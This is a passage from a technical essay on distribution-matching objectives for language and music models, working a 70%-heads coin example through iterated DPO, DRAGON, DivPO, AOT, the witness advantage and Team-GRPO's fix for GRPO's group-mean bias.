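where 2.197 is the reference model's log-odds of heads.

At $\beta=1$ the procedure works. The model goes from 90% heads to 80%, then 86%, 83% and 84%, where it settles. This is the correct solution to the regularised problem, though it is far from the 70% target because the penalty is too strong to allow more movement. At $\beta=0.1$ the correct solution is 73%, but the procedure doesn't reach it. The model drops from 90% heads to 0.3%. The next labels favour heads so strongly that it jumps to almost 100%, then it falls to 0.006% and keeps alternating between the extremes.

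The procedure settles only if $\beta$ is above about 0.61, and at that value the solution is 81% heads. Full retraining in every round can therefore be stable or come within ten percentage points of the target, but not both.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, found similar behaviour when they studied IPO in rounds, with the current model supplying part of the next round's samples and part of its reference model. They derived analogous results for DPO. If people's preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can oscillate indefinitely. If the preferences form a consistent ranking, it can collapse onto the top answer. Weaker updates and a stronger tie to a fixed reference model prevent the oscillation. When they iterated the update formula on preferences derived from human ratings of four responses at a time, more aggressive updates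 produced larger oscillations. Only the samples and the reference model change in their setting, while the preferences stay fixed, so this is an analogy for the coin and not a proof about it. It does show that refreshing the data doesn't guarantee stability, even for ordinary preferences.

The case against the three losses is weakest here, though, because the oscillation is easy to fix. The overshoot comes from training to completion on labels that go out of date during training. If each round at $\beta=0.1$ moves the log-odds only a tenth of the way towards that round's optimum, the share of heads goes from 90% to 80%, 74% and then 73%, where it stays. Graded labels also work for KTO if they are redrawn after every small step. KTO's push is proportional to the majority's lead, which falls to zero at 70% heads, so KTO would settle on the target itself.

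De Santi and colleagues change the reference model instead. In each round, their method computes the first variation at the current model, treats it as an ordinary fixed reward, and solves the usual problem with the KL penalty measured from the current model. For the coin, the update becomes

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{4(0.7-p)}{\eta},$$

with $\eta$ as the strength of the penalty within each round. This update stops only at 70%. With $\eta=1$ it goes from 90% to 80%, 73%, 70.6% and 70.1%; below about $\eta=0.42$ it no longer settles. The original reference model now has no hold on the result, unless a penalty for leaving it is part of $R$. De Santi and colleagues prove convergence for a general version of the method, but their method passes numbers to the model, not labels. *Sample What You Say* likewise gives each output a signed number derived from the squared distance.

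For a coin, graded labels carry the same information as those numbers, because DPO can recover the size of a difference from how often each side wins. A language model rarely produces the same pair of long answers twice, so each pair gets one label and DPO has to estimate the proportions from similar pairs. If the label records only which side is currently better, DPO can't recover the size, and the learning rate alone determines how far the model moves before the next correction.

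The labels also depend on an estimate of the current distribution. When the true share of heads is 80%, about 12% of groups of ten tosses contain six heads or fewer. A label based on such a group would train the model to produce more heads.

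## The case for building labels from set scores

A label can be used to move a distribution, not just to judge an output, as long as it is recomputed as the model changes. Bai and colleagues built DRAGON on this idea. Before each training step, DRAGON generates new music clips and sorts them into a positive and a negative set by scoring whole sets. It then trains on the contrast between the two with the KTO or DPO loss, using the labels for that step only. The method has improved both Fréchet distance and Vendi score, which makes it the main counterexample to the case against label-based losses.

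### How DRAGON sorts a batch

1. The current model generates two batches from the same prompts with different random seeds, so every clip has a partner in the other batch.
2. The batch with the better score becomes the positive set and the other becomes the negative set.
3. The algorithm goes through the pairs once. It swaps the two partners, scores the positive set again, and keeps the swap if the score has improved.
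4. A training step makes the positive clips more likely and the negative clips less likely.
5. The algorithm discards the labels and starts again with new clips.

The algorithm only compares the scores of two sets, so it never needs the score's gradient. The swaps never lower the positive set's score, so that set ends up scoring at least as well as either original batch.

That guarantee covers the set but not the model. Bai and colleagues justify the training step by noting that raising the average log-probability of the positive clips brings the model closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution the clips came from. Neither the paper nor its appendices prove that the model's own score then rises or that training converges. The published abstract says only that contrasting two finite sets approximates optimising a distributional reward, a qualification that an earlier version left out. *Direct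 Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025) does give convergence guarantees for diffusion models, but for a different approach that optimises the distribution itself.

### The coin under greedy swapping

Suppose again that the target is 70% heads, and the model produces two batches of ten tosses, each with nine heads and one tail. The tail is the third toss in one batch and the seventh in the other. Both batches score $-0.08$. Choosing one whole batch over the other would achieve nothing, since it would favour tails at one of those two positions and heads at the other, and the two would cancel.

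Swapping breaks the tie. If the positive set starts as the batch whose tail comes seventh, it has heads at the third toss and its partner has tails. Swapping those two outputs gives the positive set eight heads and two tails and raises its score to $-0.02$, so the algorithm keeps the swap. It rejects a swap at the seventh toss, which would bring the positive set back to nine heads. The negative set ends with ten heads, so two pairs favour tails and none favours heads. The other eight pairs are heads against heads and have no effect, because the pushes on the same output cancel in both DPO and KTO (with equal weights).

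Now suppose the model is closer to the target, with eight heads and two tails in each batch and all four tails in different positions. The first useful swap brings the positive set to seven heads, which matches the target exactly, so the algorithm rejects every further swap. Three pairs then favour tails and one favours heads, and the toss behind that one label differs from the others only in that it came later in the pass.

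If the model has overshot and each batch has five heads, the labels reverse. For example, if six pairs differ, the algorithm adds heads to the positive set until it has seven, so five pairs favour heads and one favours tails.

There is a simple rule behind these counts. Let $H$ be the number of heads in all twenty tosses. If the swaps can reach the target, the positive set ends with 7 heads and the negative set with $H-7$, so

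$$(\text{pairs favouring tails})-(\text{pairs favouring heads})=(H-7)-7=H-14.$$

For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the average of $H-14$ is $20(p-0.7)$, which is proportional to the error. When heads is very common, there are often too few tails for the swaps to reach the target, so the lead is smaller than this formula gives. The table gives the exact averages over all possible batches, calculated from the algorithm.

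| Model's share of heads | Pairs that differ | Favouring tails | Favouring heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 2.27 | 0.93 |
| 70% (target) | 4.20 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| 60% | 4.80 | 1.47 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.83 | 4.17 |

So a binary label loses the size of the error for any one toss, but the counts restore part of it. Tails leads by 85% of the differing pairs when the model is at 90% heads and by 42% when it is at 80%. The absolute lead falls only slightly, from 1.53 to 1.34, because a coin that nearly always lands heads produces few differing pairs. An exact gradient would behave similarly. The slope of the true score with respect to the model's log-odds is 0.072 at 90% and 0.064 at 80%, and in all four rows away from the target the absolute lead is 17 to 21 times the slope.

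With small training steps, KTO would settle where the labels balance, at 70.6% heads. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would settle at about 72%, because its loss also pulls towards the reference model.

Swapping removes the batch-size problem of choosing or rejecting whole batches, because the algorithm can make even large, similar batches more different by swapping one pair at a time. In a very large batch at 80% heads, tails leads heads by 62.5% of the differing pairs. Larger batches also make mistakes rarer. At 80% heads, two batches of ten together contain too few heads about 9% of the time, and their labels then favour heads. With two batches of 40, the size that Bai and colleagues used, this happens about 1% of the time.

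Their implementation departs from this ideal by spreading the swapping over several processors, each of which starts from the same two sets and swaps only its own share of the pairs. According to a comment in the pseudocode, swapping all the pairs would be more accurate but slower. With the coin, each processor would work to correct the whole error by itself, so more labels would point the same way and the counts would be less informative about the size of the error.

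### Training a music generator on the labels

A diffusion model generates a clip by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It doesn't directly provide the probability of a finished clip, which DPO and KTO need. The diffusion versions of these losses use restoration errors instead. Take a clip $x_0$, add noise to obtain $x_t$, and let the trained model $f_\theta$ and the reference model $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ each try to recover the original:

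$$A_\theta(x_0,x_t,t)=\|x_0-f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2-\|x_0-f_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

$A_\theta$ replaces the log-ratio and is positive if the trained model does better on the clip than the reference model. DPO increases the gap in $A_\theta$ between a positive clip and its negative partner. KTO compares each clip's $A_\theta$ with a batch average, which serves as its reference point.

Bai and colleagues applied this to a text-to-music model that generates 32-second instrumental clips. The model had been pre-trained on 3,600 hours of licensed music. Each training step used two clips for each of 40 prompts. The current model produced about 90% of the clips, and the reference model produced the rest as an anchor for quality.

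The paper trained separate models on 20 rewards, some scoring single clips and others scoring sets, and tested them on 2,185 prompts with one clip per prompt. On average, a model beat the original model 81.45% of the time on the reward it was trained on. For the eight rewards based on the Fréchet distance of a whole set, the average was 81.5%. The paper also gives 81.4% for the eight per-song versions, which split one clip into short chunks and compare the chunks with the reference music. But the results it lists for those versions average 74.7%, so the overall average is probably a little too high.

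The per-song runs used the same loss, starting model and reference collections as the set-distance runs, but a per-song distance gives every clip its own score, so ordinary labels suffice. Models trained on per-song distances lost 17.7% of their Vendi diversity on average, and models trained on set distances lost 3.2%. One would expect this difference if the constructed labels carry information about the set, because a clip near the centre of the reference music always has a good per-song score, however many similar clips the model already produces.

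DRAGON can also train a model directly for diversity. Using the Vendi score as the reward raised that score from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 40.84%. But quality fell sharply, and the model beat the original on predicted aesthetics only 21.1% of the time. Choosing at random between the Vendi and aesthetics rewards at each step gave a Vendi score of 13.6 and an aesthetics win rate of 52.1%. The Vendi scores compare clips made for different prompts, so they don't show whether the model produces varied clips for the same prompt.

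### How much the set scores improved

A win rate shows how consistently a model improves, not how much. For set scores, Bai and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 40 clips and counted how often the trained model's subset had the better score. Even a small average gain can produce a high win rate. One model, trained on the distance to the licensed music library, won 73.6% of these comparisons while its average distance fell only from 0.214 to 0.207. On the full test set of 2,185 clips, the distance did not improve, going from 0.107 to 0.108. The other seven set distances did improve on the full test set, by amounts ranging from less than 1% to 11%.

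Greedy swapping can find a much better set among existing clips, but training a model to produce such sets is harder, so the labels themselves may not be the weak step. In a separate test, greedy swapping selected one clip from each of 2,185 pairs, with one clip in each pair from the original model and the other from a model trained on aesthetics. The two models' complete outputs had distances of 0.106 and 0.116 from the licensed library, and the selected set had a distance of 0.074. Selecting the clip with the better per-song distance from each pair gave 0.092.

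The gains also depended heavily on how the distance was measured. The next table shows four models, each trained on one version of the Fréchet distance and tested on all four. Each version pairs a reference collection, either the licensed library or the public Song Describer collection, with an encoder that turns clips into vectors. The encoder is either the music model's own autoencoder or CLAP, a network that places audio and text in the same space. A win rate of 50% means no change.

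| Trained on | Autoencoder, licensed | Autoencoder, Song Describer | CLAP, licensed | CLAP, Song Describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, licensed | 70.5% | 58.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoder, Song Describer | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CLAP, licensed | 61.5% | 50.2% | 73.6% | 29.9% |
| CLAP, Song Describer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 83.2% |

Training on one encoder often made the other encoder's score much worse. In a more extreme case, the reference collection was 870 music descriptions written by a language model. The trained model won 99.8% of comparisons on that reward, but only 1.3% and 0.0% on the two CLAP distances to real music. The problem lies more with Fréchet distance than with labels, since a method that optimised the same score perfectly could have the same side effects.

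Training on an ordinary reward sometimes improved a set score more than training on that score itself. Training on the autoencoder distance to the licensed library reduced that distance from 7.47 to 6.66 on the full test set, while training on CLAP score, which rates how well a single clip matches its prompt, reduced it to 6.22. The lowest value, 6.14, came from training on a different set reward, the distance to the library's captions. A better set score after training therefore does not by itself show that set-level labels were necessary.

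DRAGON compares DPO and KTO on predicted aesthetics, a reward that scores single clips. DPO won 88.9% of the time, KTO with paired clips 85.2% and KTO with unpaired clips 80.0%. DPO trained more steadily, but KTO improved faster. Every run on a set score then used paired KTO, so the direct evidence for set scores covers only KTO. It is reasonable to expect DPO to behave similarly, since the two were close on aesthetics, but the paper doesn't test this, and it doesn't test NPO at all.

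The listening test also didn't include a model trained on a set score. Twenty-one people compared five-second excerpts from the original model with excerpts from two trained models, and preferred the trained models 60.2% and 61.0% of the time. One of these models was trained on predicted aesthetics and the other on a per-song distance.

The researchers did not run a rival method on the same set score. They mention GRPO as a possible alternative and sketch a version of KTO that replaces the binary label with a graded weight, but they report no set-level results for either. Their experiments show that constructed labels can work, but not whether they work better than using the numeric scores directly.

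### Rare and good against common and poor

Labels are simpler to construct when the goal is varied answers to one prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how pairs are chosen. Its method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores each with a reward model. Answers near the top of the score range form one pool and answers near the bottom form another, with a parameter $\rho$ setting the width of the pools as a percentage of the range. The chosen answer is the most unusual in the top pool, and the rejected answer is the most typical in the bottom pool.

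"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare among the sampled answers, or that another language model picks it as the most distinctive. The first definition is directly linked to the theory of set scores, because entropy's first variation is higher for less probable outputs. Preferring the less probable of two equally good answers therefore means preferring the one that would increase entropy faster. The constructed label is the sign of the difference in first variation between the two answers, measured at the model that supplied the samples.

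In the clearest test, Lanchantin and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. Every answer in the correct format counted as equally good, so the two answers in each main pair were both valid and differed only in rarity. The researchers added some pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect the format. They generated 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers.

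| Training | Average share of distinct attributes | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed data | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, fresh samples | 8.5% | almost 100% |
| DivPO by word frequency, fixed data | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO by word frequency, fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Training on fresh samples made ordinary DPO's outputs less diverse and DivPO's more diverse. So refreshing the data doesn't help by itself if the labels don't reflect the distribution.

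The good result with fixed data is consistent with the case against fixed labels, because this task sets no target frequency for any name and so training has no particular point at which to stop. If training made Astrid far rarer than other names, the count of distinct names would barely change, but the same error would make a survey simulation fail. Lanchantin and colleagues do report that the most common names became more evenly distributed, so the gain was not confined to names that appear once.

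DivPO's second task has no rule for which answers are valid. The model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model judged quality. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. Raising $\rho$ increased diversity and reduced quality. The diversity gain also depended on the criterion. At a higher quality level, the number of distinct words rose from the original model's by 35.1% with the probability criterion, by 15.7% with word frequency and by only 2% with the language-model judge.

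The recipe allows some variation in how one builds the pools. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), a later paper on response diversity, reimplements DivPO using the top and bottom quarters of the answers as the pools and entropy as the diversity measure.

A label can also apply to a whole group of outputs, without being divided among its members. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) extends DPO and IPO to preferences between such groups. The paper reports more uniform random numbers, less gender and race bias in generated images, and better, more varied fiction.

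### A distribution of rewards is not a distributional reward

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) solves a different problem from these methods, despite its name. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) note that DPO compares outputs one pair at a time. They instead want the implicit rewards of all the positive outputs, taken together, to dominate those of all the negative outputs, so that the lowest positive reward exceeds the lowest negative one, the median positive reward exceeds the median negative one, and so on for every quantile.

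Sorting makes this easy to compute. For a batch of $b$ positive and $b$ negative outputs, calculate the log-ratios $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's. Sort each list from smallest to largest, and apply the DPO loss to outputs with the same rank:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AOT}}=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)})\big)$$

Suppose the positive outputs have log-ratios 3 and 1, and their negative partners have 0 and 2. The second pair is in the wrong order, so DPO gives it the most weight. AOT sorts each set first, so it compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and both are in the right order. Dominance is a weaker condition than getting every pair right, and it doesn't require paired data.

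Melnyk and colleagues' method requires labels. For datasets in which each answer had ratings for qualities such as helpfulness or safety, they added up the ratings and split the answers at the median. "Distributional" refers to the spread of implicit rewards over outputs that already have labels. Their theorem concerns the same spread, and shows that the expected violation of dominance approaches its minimum at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The method works well for ordinary preferences. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the unpaired version scored 31.3, against 27.4 for DPO and 24.9 for KTO.

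AOT does no better than DPO on the coin example. If tails is labelled positive and heads negative, all the tails have the same log-ratio and so do all the heads. Sorting them therefore has no effect, the loss reduces to DPO's, and the model moves towards always producing tails. AOT could train on the positive and negative sets that DRAGON constructs, but the information about the 70% target would still have to come from how those sets were built.

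## The case for giving each output a numerical credit

When a language model simulates a coin or a survey, the trainer often knows what probability each answer should have. The trainer can then count how often each answer appears in a group of outputs and, without labels, give each output a *credit*, a signed number for how much it helped or hurt the match between those frequencies and the target probabilities. GRPO can use these credits directly as rewards.

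*Sample What You Say* develops this approach for prompts with a finite list of outcomes. It starts from the observation that language models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct correctly named the distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of six common distribution families. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

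### Why a shared score vanishes in GRPO

In GRPO, a score shared by the whole group leaves every advantage at zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original method does, doesn't change this. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and the quotient is still zero. In a ten-step pilot run with a shared score, the gradient was zero at every step.

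One fix is to sample several groups for the same prompt and compare their scores. Suppose the target is 70% heads and we sample two groups of ten tosses. The first has nine heads and one tail and scores $-0.08$, while the second has eight heads and two tails and scores $-0.02$. Each toss in the first group then gets a credit of $-0.03$, and each toss in the second gets $+0.03$. Training therefore raises the probability of heads eight times and lowers it nine times, and it raises the probability of tails twice and lowers it once. The net effect favours tails, as it should, but most of the updates cancel and sampling noise can easily hide the small remainder.

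The repaired score can also favour the wrong model, because it penalises sampling error along with the model's own error. Even a perfect model's finite sample rarely matches the target exactly. *Sample What You Say* gives an example in which one outcome should have probability 90% and 64 rare outcomes should share the other 10%. In groups of 64 samples, the average total variation distance between a perfect model's samples and the target is 0.106. A model that only produces the common outcome always has a distance of 0.1, so it scores better.

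### The witness advantage

A better credit comes from differentiating the squared distance. Let $q(x)$ be the target probability of outcome $x$ and $\pi_\theta(x)$ the model's. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the direction that reduces the distance fastest is

$$-\nabla_\theta\sum_x\big(\pi_\theta(x)-q(x)\big)^2=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[2\big(q(x)-\pi_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\Big].$$

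The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, and GRPO's update has the same form: each output's credit multiplies the direction that makes that output more likely. So the correct credit for an output is $2(q(x)-\pi_\theta(x))$. The only unknown is $\pi_\theta(x)$, and the trainer can estimate it from the rest of the group. The result is the *witness advantage*:

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

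Here $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other outputs in the group that have the same outcome as output $i$. The name comes from the theory of maximum mean discrepancy, where the witness function measures how much more probability each outcome has under one distribution than under the other. Outputs that state no valid outcome count as one extra outcome with a target probability of zero.

In the group of nine heads and one tail, each head has eight heads among the other nine tosses, so its credit is $2(0.7-8/9)=-0.38$. The tail has no tails among the other nine, so its credit is $2(0.3-0)=+0.60$. Averaged over many groups, the credit for heads minus the credit for tails is $4(0.7-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of heads. This is the difference in first variation from the fixed-point condition. A fixed label lacks this quantity, but the witness advantage supplies it and updates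 it with every group.

If each toss were included in its own frequency, the model would end up too concentrated. The frequency would equal $1/G$ plus $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out frequency, where $G$ is the group size. The constant $1/G$ has no effect on average, but the factor $(G-1)/G$ would make the penalty on common outcomes slightly too weak.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from these credits, which introduces a similar error by adding a small push towards concentration, with weight $1/G$, to the expected update. For groups of three or more, *Sample What You Say* proves that this moves the best attainable model by at most $1/(G-2)$ in total variation, or 0.016 in groups of 64. For the coin, the model would settle at 70.3% heads.

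### Training a small model to sample

The experiments ran for 600 steps, with four prompts per step and groups of 64 outputs, and took about an hour on one GPU. The 80 training prompts came from five families of distributions: biased coin, binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf. The researchers then tested the model on new parameters for these families and on 100 targets from five new families, such as the highest of several dice rolls.

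Their error measure is *excess TV*, the total variation distance between the model's samples and the target, minus a perfect sampler's average distance with the same number of draws. Zero means the model samples as well as a perfect sampler. They also checked whether training had damaged other abilities, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. They compared the results with supervised cross-entropy training, which computes the model's probability for each possible outcome and adjusts these probabilities towards the target. The first two rows leave out the Zipf targets.

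| | Untrained model | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess TV, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy fitted the familiar distributions better, while the witness advantage did somewhat better on new families and preserved the model's other abilities. The difference in preserved abilities is the largest in the table, but it isn't a fair test of the two objectives because the researchers didn't tune the cross-entropy run to preserve abilities. That run had no KL penalty, and its learning rate was five times as high as in the GRPO runs. The researchers also note that earlier work trained small adapters with a similar loss for at most 50 steps and reported little change on a test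 of conversation. The comparison therefore shows that the witness advantage can preserve abilities, but it doesn't show that training with cross-entropy has to destroy them.

The best method without training was to tune the sampling temperature separately for each target, using knowledge of that target, but it reached only 0.478 on the new families. Rewarding diversity alone raised excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663, because some targets, such as a coin that should almost never land heads, need less randomness than the untrained model had.

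The improvement transfers to new families, but unevenly. On the family that counts empty boxes, excess TV rose from 0.615 to 0.623. A separate run that trained on a single geometric distribution removed 33% of the excess TV on the new families, compared with 36% in the main run. Most of the 33% came from two of the five families, and the model got worse on two others. It largely ignored the parameter in the prompt and sampled accurately only when that parameter was close to the one it had trained on. A good pooled score on new families therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to follow stated probabilities.

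The subgroup-score reward did badly on the training targets. With four subgroups of 64, median total variation outside the Zipf family ended at 0.55, where the untrained model had started. Excess TV on coins rose from 0.361 to 0.440, while the witness advantage reduced it to 0.034. On the new families the gap was much narrower. The subgroup score removed 25% to 31% of the excess TV, depending on group size, and the witness advantage removed 34% to 39%, with overlapping confidence intervals. So a group-level score does carry some signal, although it is a weak one. (A version of the witness advantage that keeps only the sign worked about as well as the full version outside the Zipf family.)

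In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained the model on draws from urns and on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in each country. The prompts listed the probability of every option. Excess TV fell from 0.26 to 0.03 on unseen survey questions, and from 0.48 to 0.15 on a task that was not part of training, about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the context, excess TV fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, which is more than the estimated noise. The change in IFEval was within its noise range.

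### The sign error in the group mean

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward to reduce noise. This is harmless for an ordinary reward, because one output doesn't affect the others' rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean changes the objective when rewards depend on the group.

The reason is simple. Up to a constant factor, an output's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. If an output raises its groupmates' rewards, for instance by being different from them, the amount subtracted goes up and the output's advantage goes down. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward that output $y$ can expect, and let $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that its groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group. On average, training gives each output a credit proportional to

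$$\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y).$$

The true gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha=1$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, has $\alpha=0$ without a group-mean baseline. GRPO has $\alpha=-1/(G-1)$. The name "tournament" refers to this negative weight, which rewards an output for lowering its groupmates' scores.

A designer might want each output to earn only its own reward, with no credit for its effect on the group. Gao and colleagues accept this as a possible goal. It requires $\alpha=0$, so GRPO doesn't meet it, because its weight is negative at every group size.

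Their reward for matching a distribution is

$$r_i=2q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i).$$

Its average over the group is, in expectation, minus the squared distance to the target plus a constant, so the group's average reward measures the right thing. For the coin, a head can expect a reward of $1.4-p$ and a tail $0.6-(1-p)$. An extra head also makes the other heads less distinctive, which costs them $p$ in total, and an extra tail costs the other tails $1-p$. Training settles where heads and tails earn equal credit:

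$$1.4-(1+\alpha)p=0.6-(1+\alpha)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.5+\frac{0.4}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ the formula gives 70%, as intended. With $\alpha=0$ it gives 90%, so REINFORCE would on average leave a coin that starts at 90% heads unchanged. GRPO with four samples has $\alpha=-1/3$, for which the formula gives 110%. This is impossible, so training ends at 100% heads. Larger groups bring $\alpha$ closer to zero, and the result falls towards 90% but never below it.

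### Two samples, and the link to DPO

With two samples per prompt, the advantage of the first output is $(r_1-r_2)/2$. Any bonus that depends symmetrically on the pair, such as a reward for being different, appears in both $r_1$ and $r_2$ and cancels. For the coin, a head and a tail sampled together get rewards of 1.4 and 0.6. Two heads get 0.4 each and two tails get $-0.4$ each, so matching pairs have zero advantage and don't change the model. Mixed pairs always raise the probability of heads, however common heads already is, so the model goes to 100% heads.

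The cancellation is not always complete. A popular diversity reward multiplies an answer's quality by one plus a multiple $\lambda$ of its distance from its groupmates. With two samples, the advantage becomes

$$A_1=\tfrac12(c_1-c_2)(1+\lambda d_{12}),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two qualities and $d_{12}$ is the distance. Two different good answers get zero credit, just like two copies of one good answer. The distance now only amplifies differences in quality, so raising $\lambda$ strengthens the push towards the single best answer.

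DPO also compares two outputs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and without GRPO's usual clipping of large updates, GRPO and DPO push in the same pairwise directions, making a successful output more likely relative to a failed one, and differ only in the positive weight on each pair. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) also derives a common contrastive objective for the two methods, and treats group size as affecting only how precisely GRPO estimates it. In its experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with one eighth of the samples, which makes small groups attractive for ordinary rewards. When rewards depend on the group, however, group size also changes $\alpha$, and a group of two gives the worst value.

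Part of this algebra carries over to preference losses. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a family of losses that need only the difference between two rewards, or a preference that reflects this difference. Any term common to both rewards drops out, as $\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. So if a trainer adds the same diversity bonus to both members of a pair and then labels the one with the higher total as preferred, the bonus can't affect the label. In the coin example, the label would always be "heads beats tails". DPO and IPO would therefore learn nothing about diversity from such data.

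This problem is narrower than the one with fixed labels. It arises only when a label is based on the pair alone, and refreshing the pairs doesn't solve it. But a label can also use information from outside the pair. DivPO measures how rare an answer is among many samples before it picks a pair, and DRAGON compares whole sets. A trainer could likewise compute witness advantages in a group of 64 and prefer the output with the higher advantage. The label would then favour tails when the group contains too many heads.

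### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to credit each output with the difference it makes to the whole group. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set $S$, computed as if $S$ were the entire group, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the actual group. The Team-GRPO credit is

$$A_i^{\text{team}}=R(\mathcal{G})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_i\}),$$

which is $G$ times the change in the group's average reward when output $i$ joins. The subtracted term doesn't depend on output $i$, so it reduces noise without bias, and the expected update follows the true gradient.

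In the group of nine heads and one tail, the total reward is 5.2. Removing the tail leaves a total of 3.6, so the tail's credit is $5.2-\frac{10}{9}\times3.6=1.2$. Removing one head leaves a total of 4.8, so each head's credit is $-0.13$. The table compares the credits each method gives in this group.

| | Each head | The tail |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, shared group score | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, Gao and colleagues' reward | $-0.009$ | $+0.08$ |
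| Witness advantage, before subtracting the mean | $-0.38$ | $+0.60$ |
| Witness advantage, after subtracting the mean | $-0.10$ | $+0.88$ |
| Team-GRPO | $-0.13$ | $+1.20$ |

With only two samples, removing one leaves a single output with nothing to compare it to. In that case, Team-GRPO uses the sum $r_1+r_2$, minus a baseline estimated from the other output and the rest of the batch. The sum keeps information that the difference loses. When 90% of outputs are heads, the total reward averages 0.92 for pairs containing a given head and 1.72 for pairs containing a given tail, so training makes tails more common. The two averages are equal at 70% heads.

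The extra computation is small when the reward depends on distances or matches between pairs, because the trainer can reuse values it already has. If a judge has to score the set as a whole, each group needs another $G$ judgements. Team-GRPO's credits are also noisier than those from a standard group baseline. In exact calculations for one example, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high with groups of four or more, and 5.3 times as high with groups of three.

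### A factor of two

The witness advantage looks almost the same as Gao and colleagues' reward, but it subtracts $2\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ where their reward subtracts $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$. This factor of two determines whether ordinary GRPO comes close to the target.

When two tosses both land heads, the match lowers the reward of both. Changing one to tails would remove its own penalty and the equal penalty it causes for the other. The full effect of a toss on the group is therefore twice its own penalty. The witness advantage already includes both halves, because it comes from the gradient of the distance. Gao and colleagues' reward includes only one half, so the training method has to add the other. Team-GRPO adds it, REINFORCE leaves it out, and GRPO subtracts a little of it.

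With the witness advantage as the reward, the balance point for the coin becomes $p=0.5+0.2/(1+\alpha)$. That is exactly 70% when $\alpha=0$ and close to it when $\alpha$ is a small negative number. The next table applies the two formulas to different group sizes.

| Samples per group | GRPO, Gao and colleagues' reward | Witness advantage, mean subtracted | Team-GRPO, Gao and colleagues' reward |
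|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 70% |
| 64 | 90.6% | 70.3% | 70% |

So the sign error is serious in small groups but nearly harmless for the witness advantage at the group size that *Sample What You Say* used. Applying Team-GRPO to the witness advantage would overcorrect, doubling the penalty a second time and taking the coin to 60% heads.

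Adjusting the coefficient can also fix GRPO in this case. With $G$ samples, the penalty on matches has to be $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ times the frequency, so the multiplier is 3 with four samples and 2.03 with 64. No coefficient works with two samples, and none is exactly right for rewards that multiply quality by distance. In Gao and colleagues' calculations for one such reward, the best coefficient they tried reached 11% of the optimal score with two samples, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

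### Survey answers from a larger model

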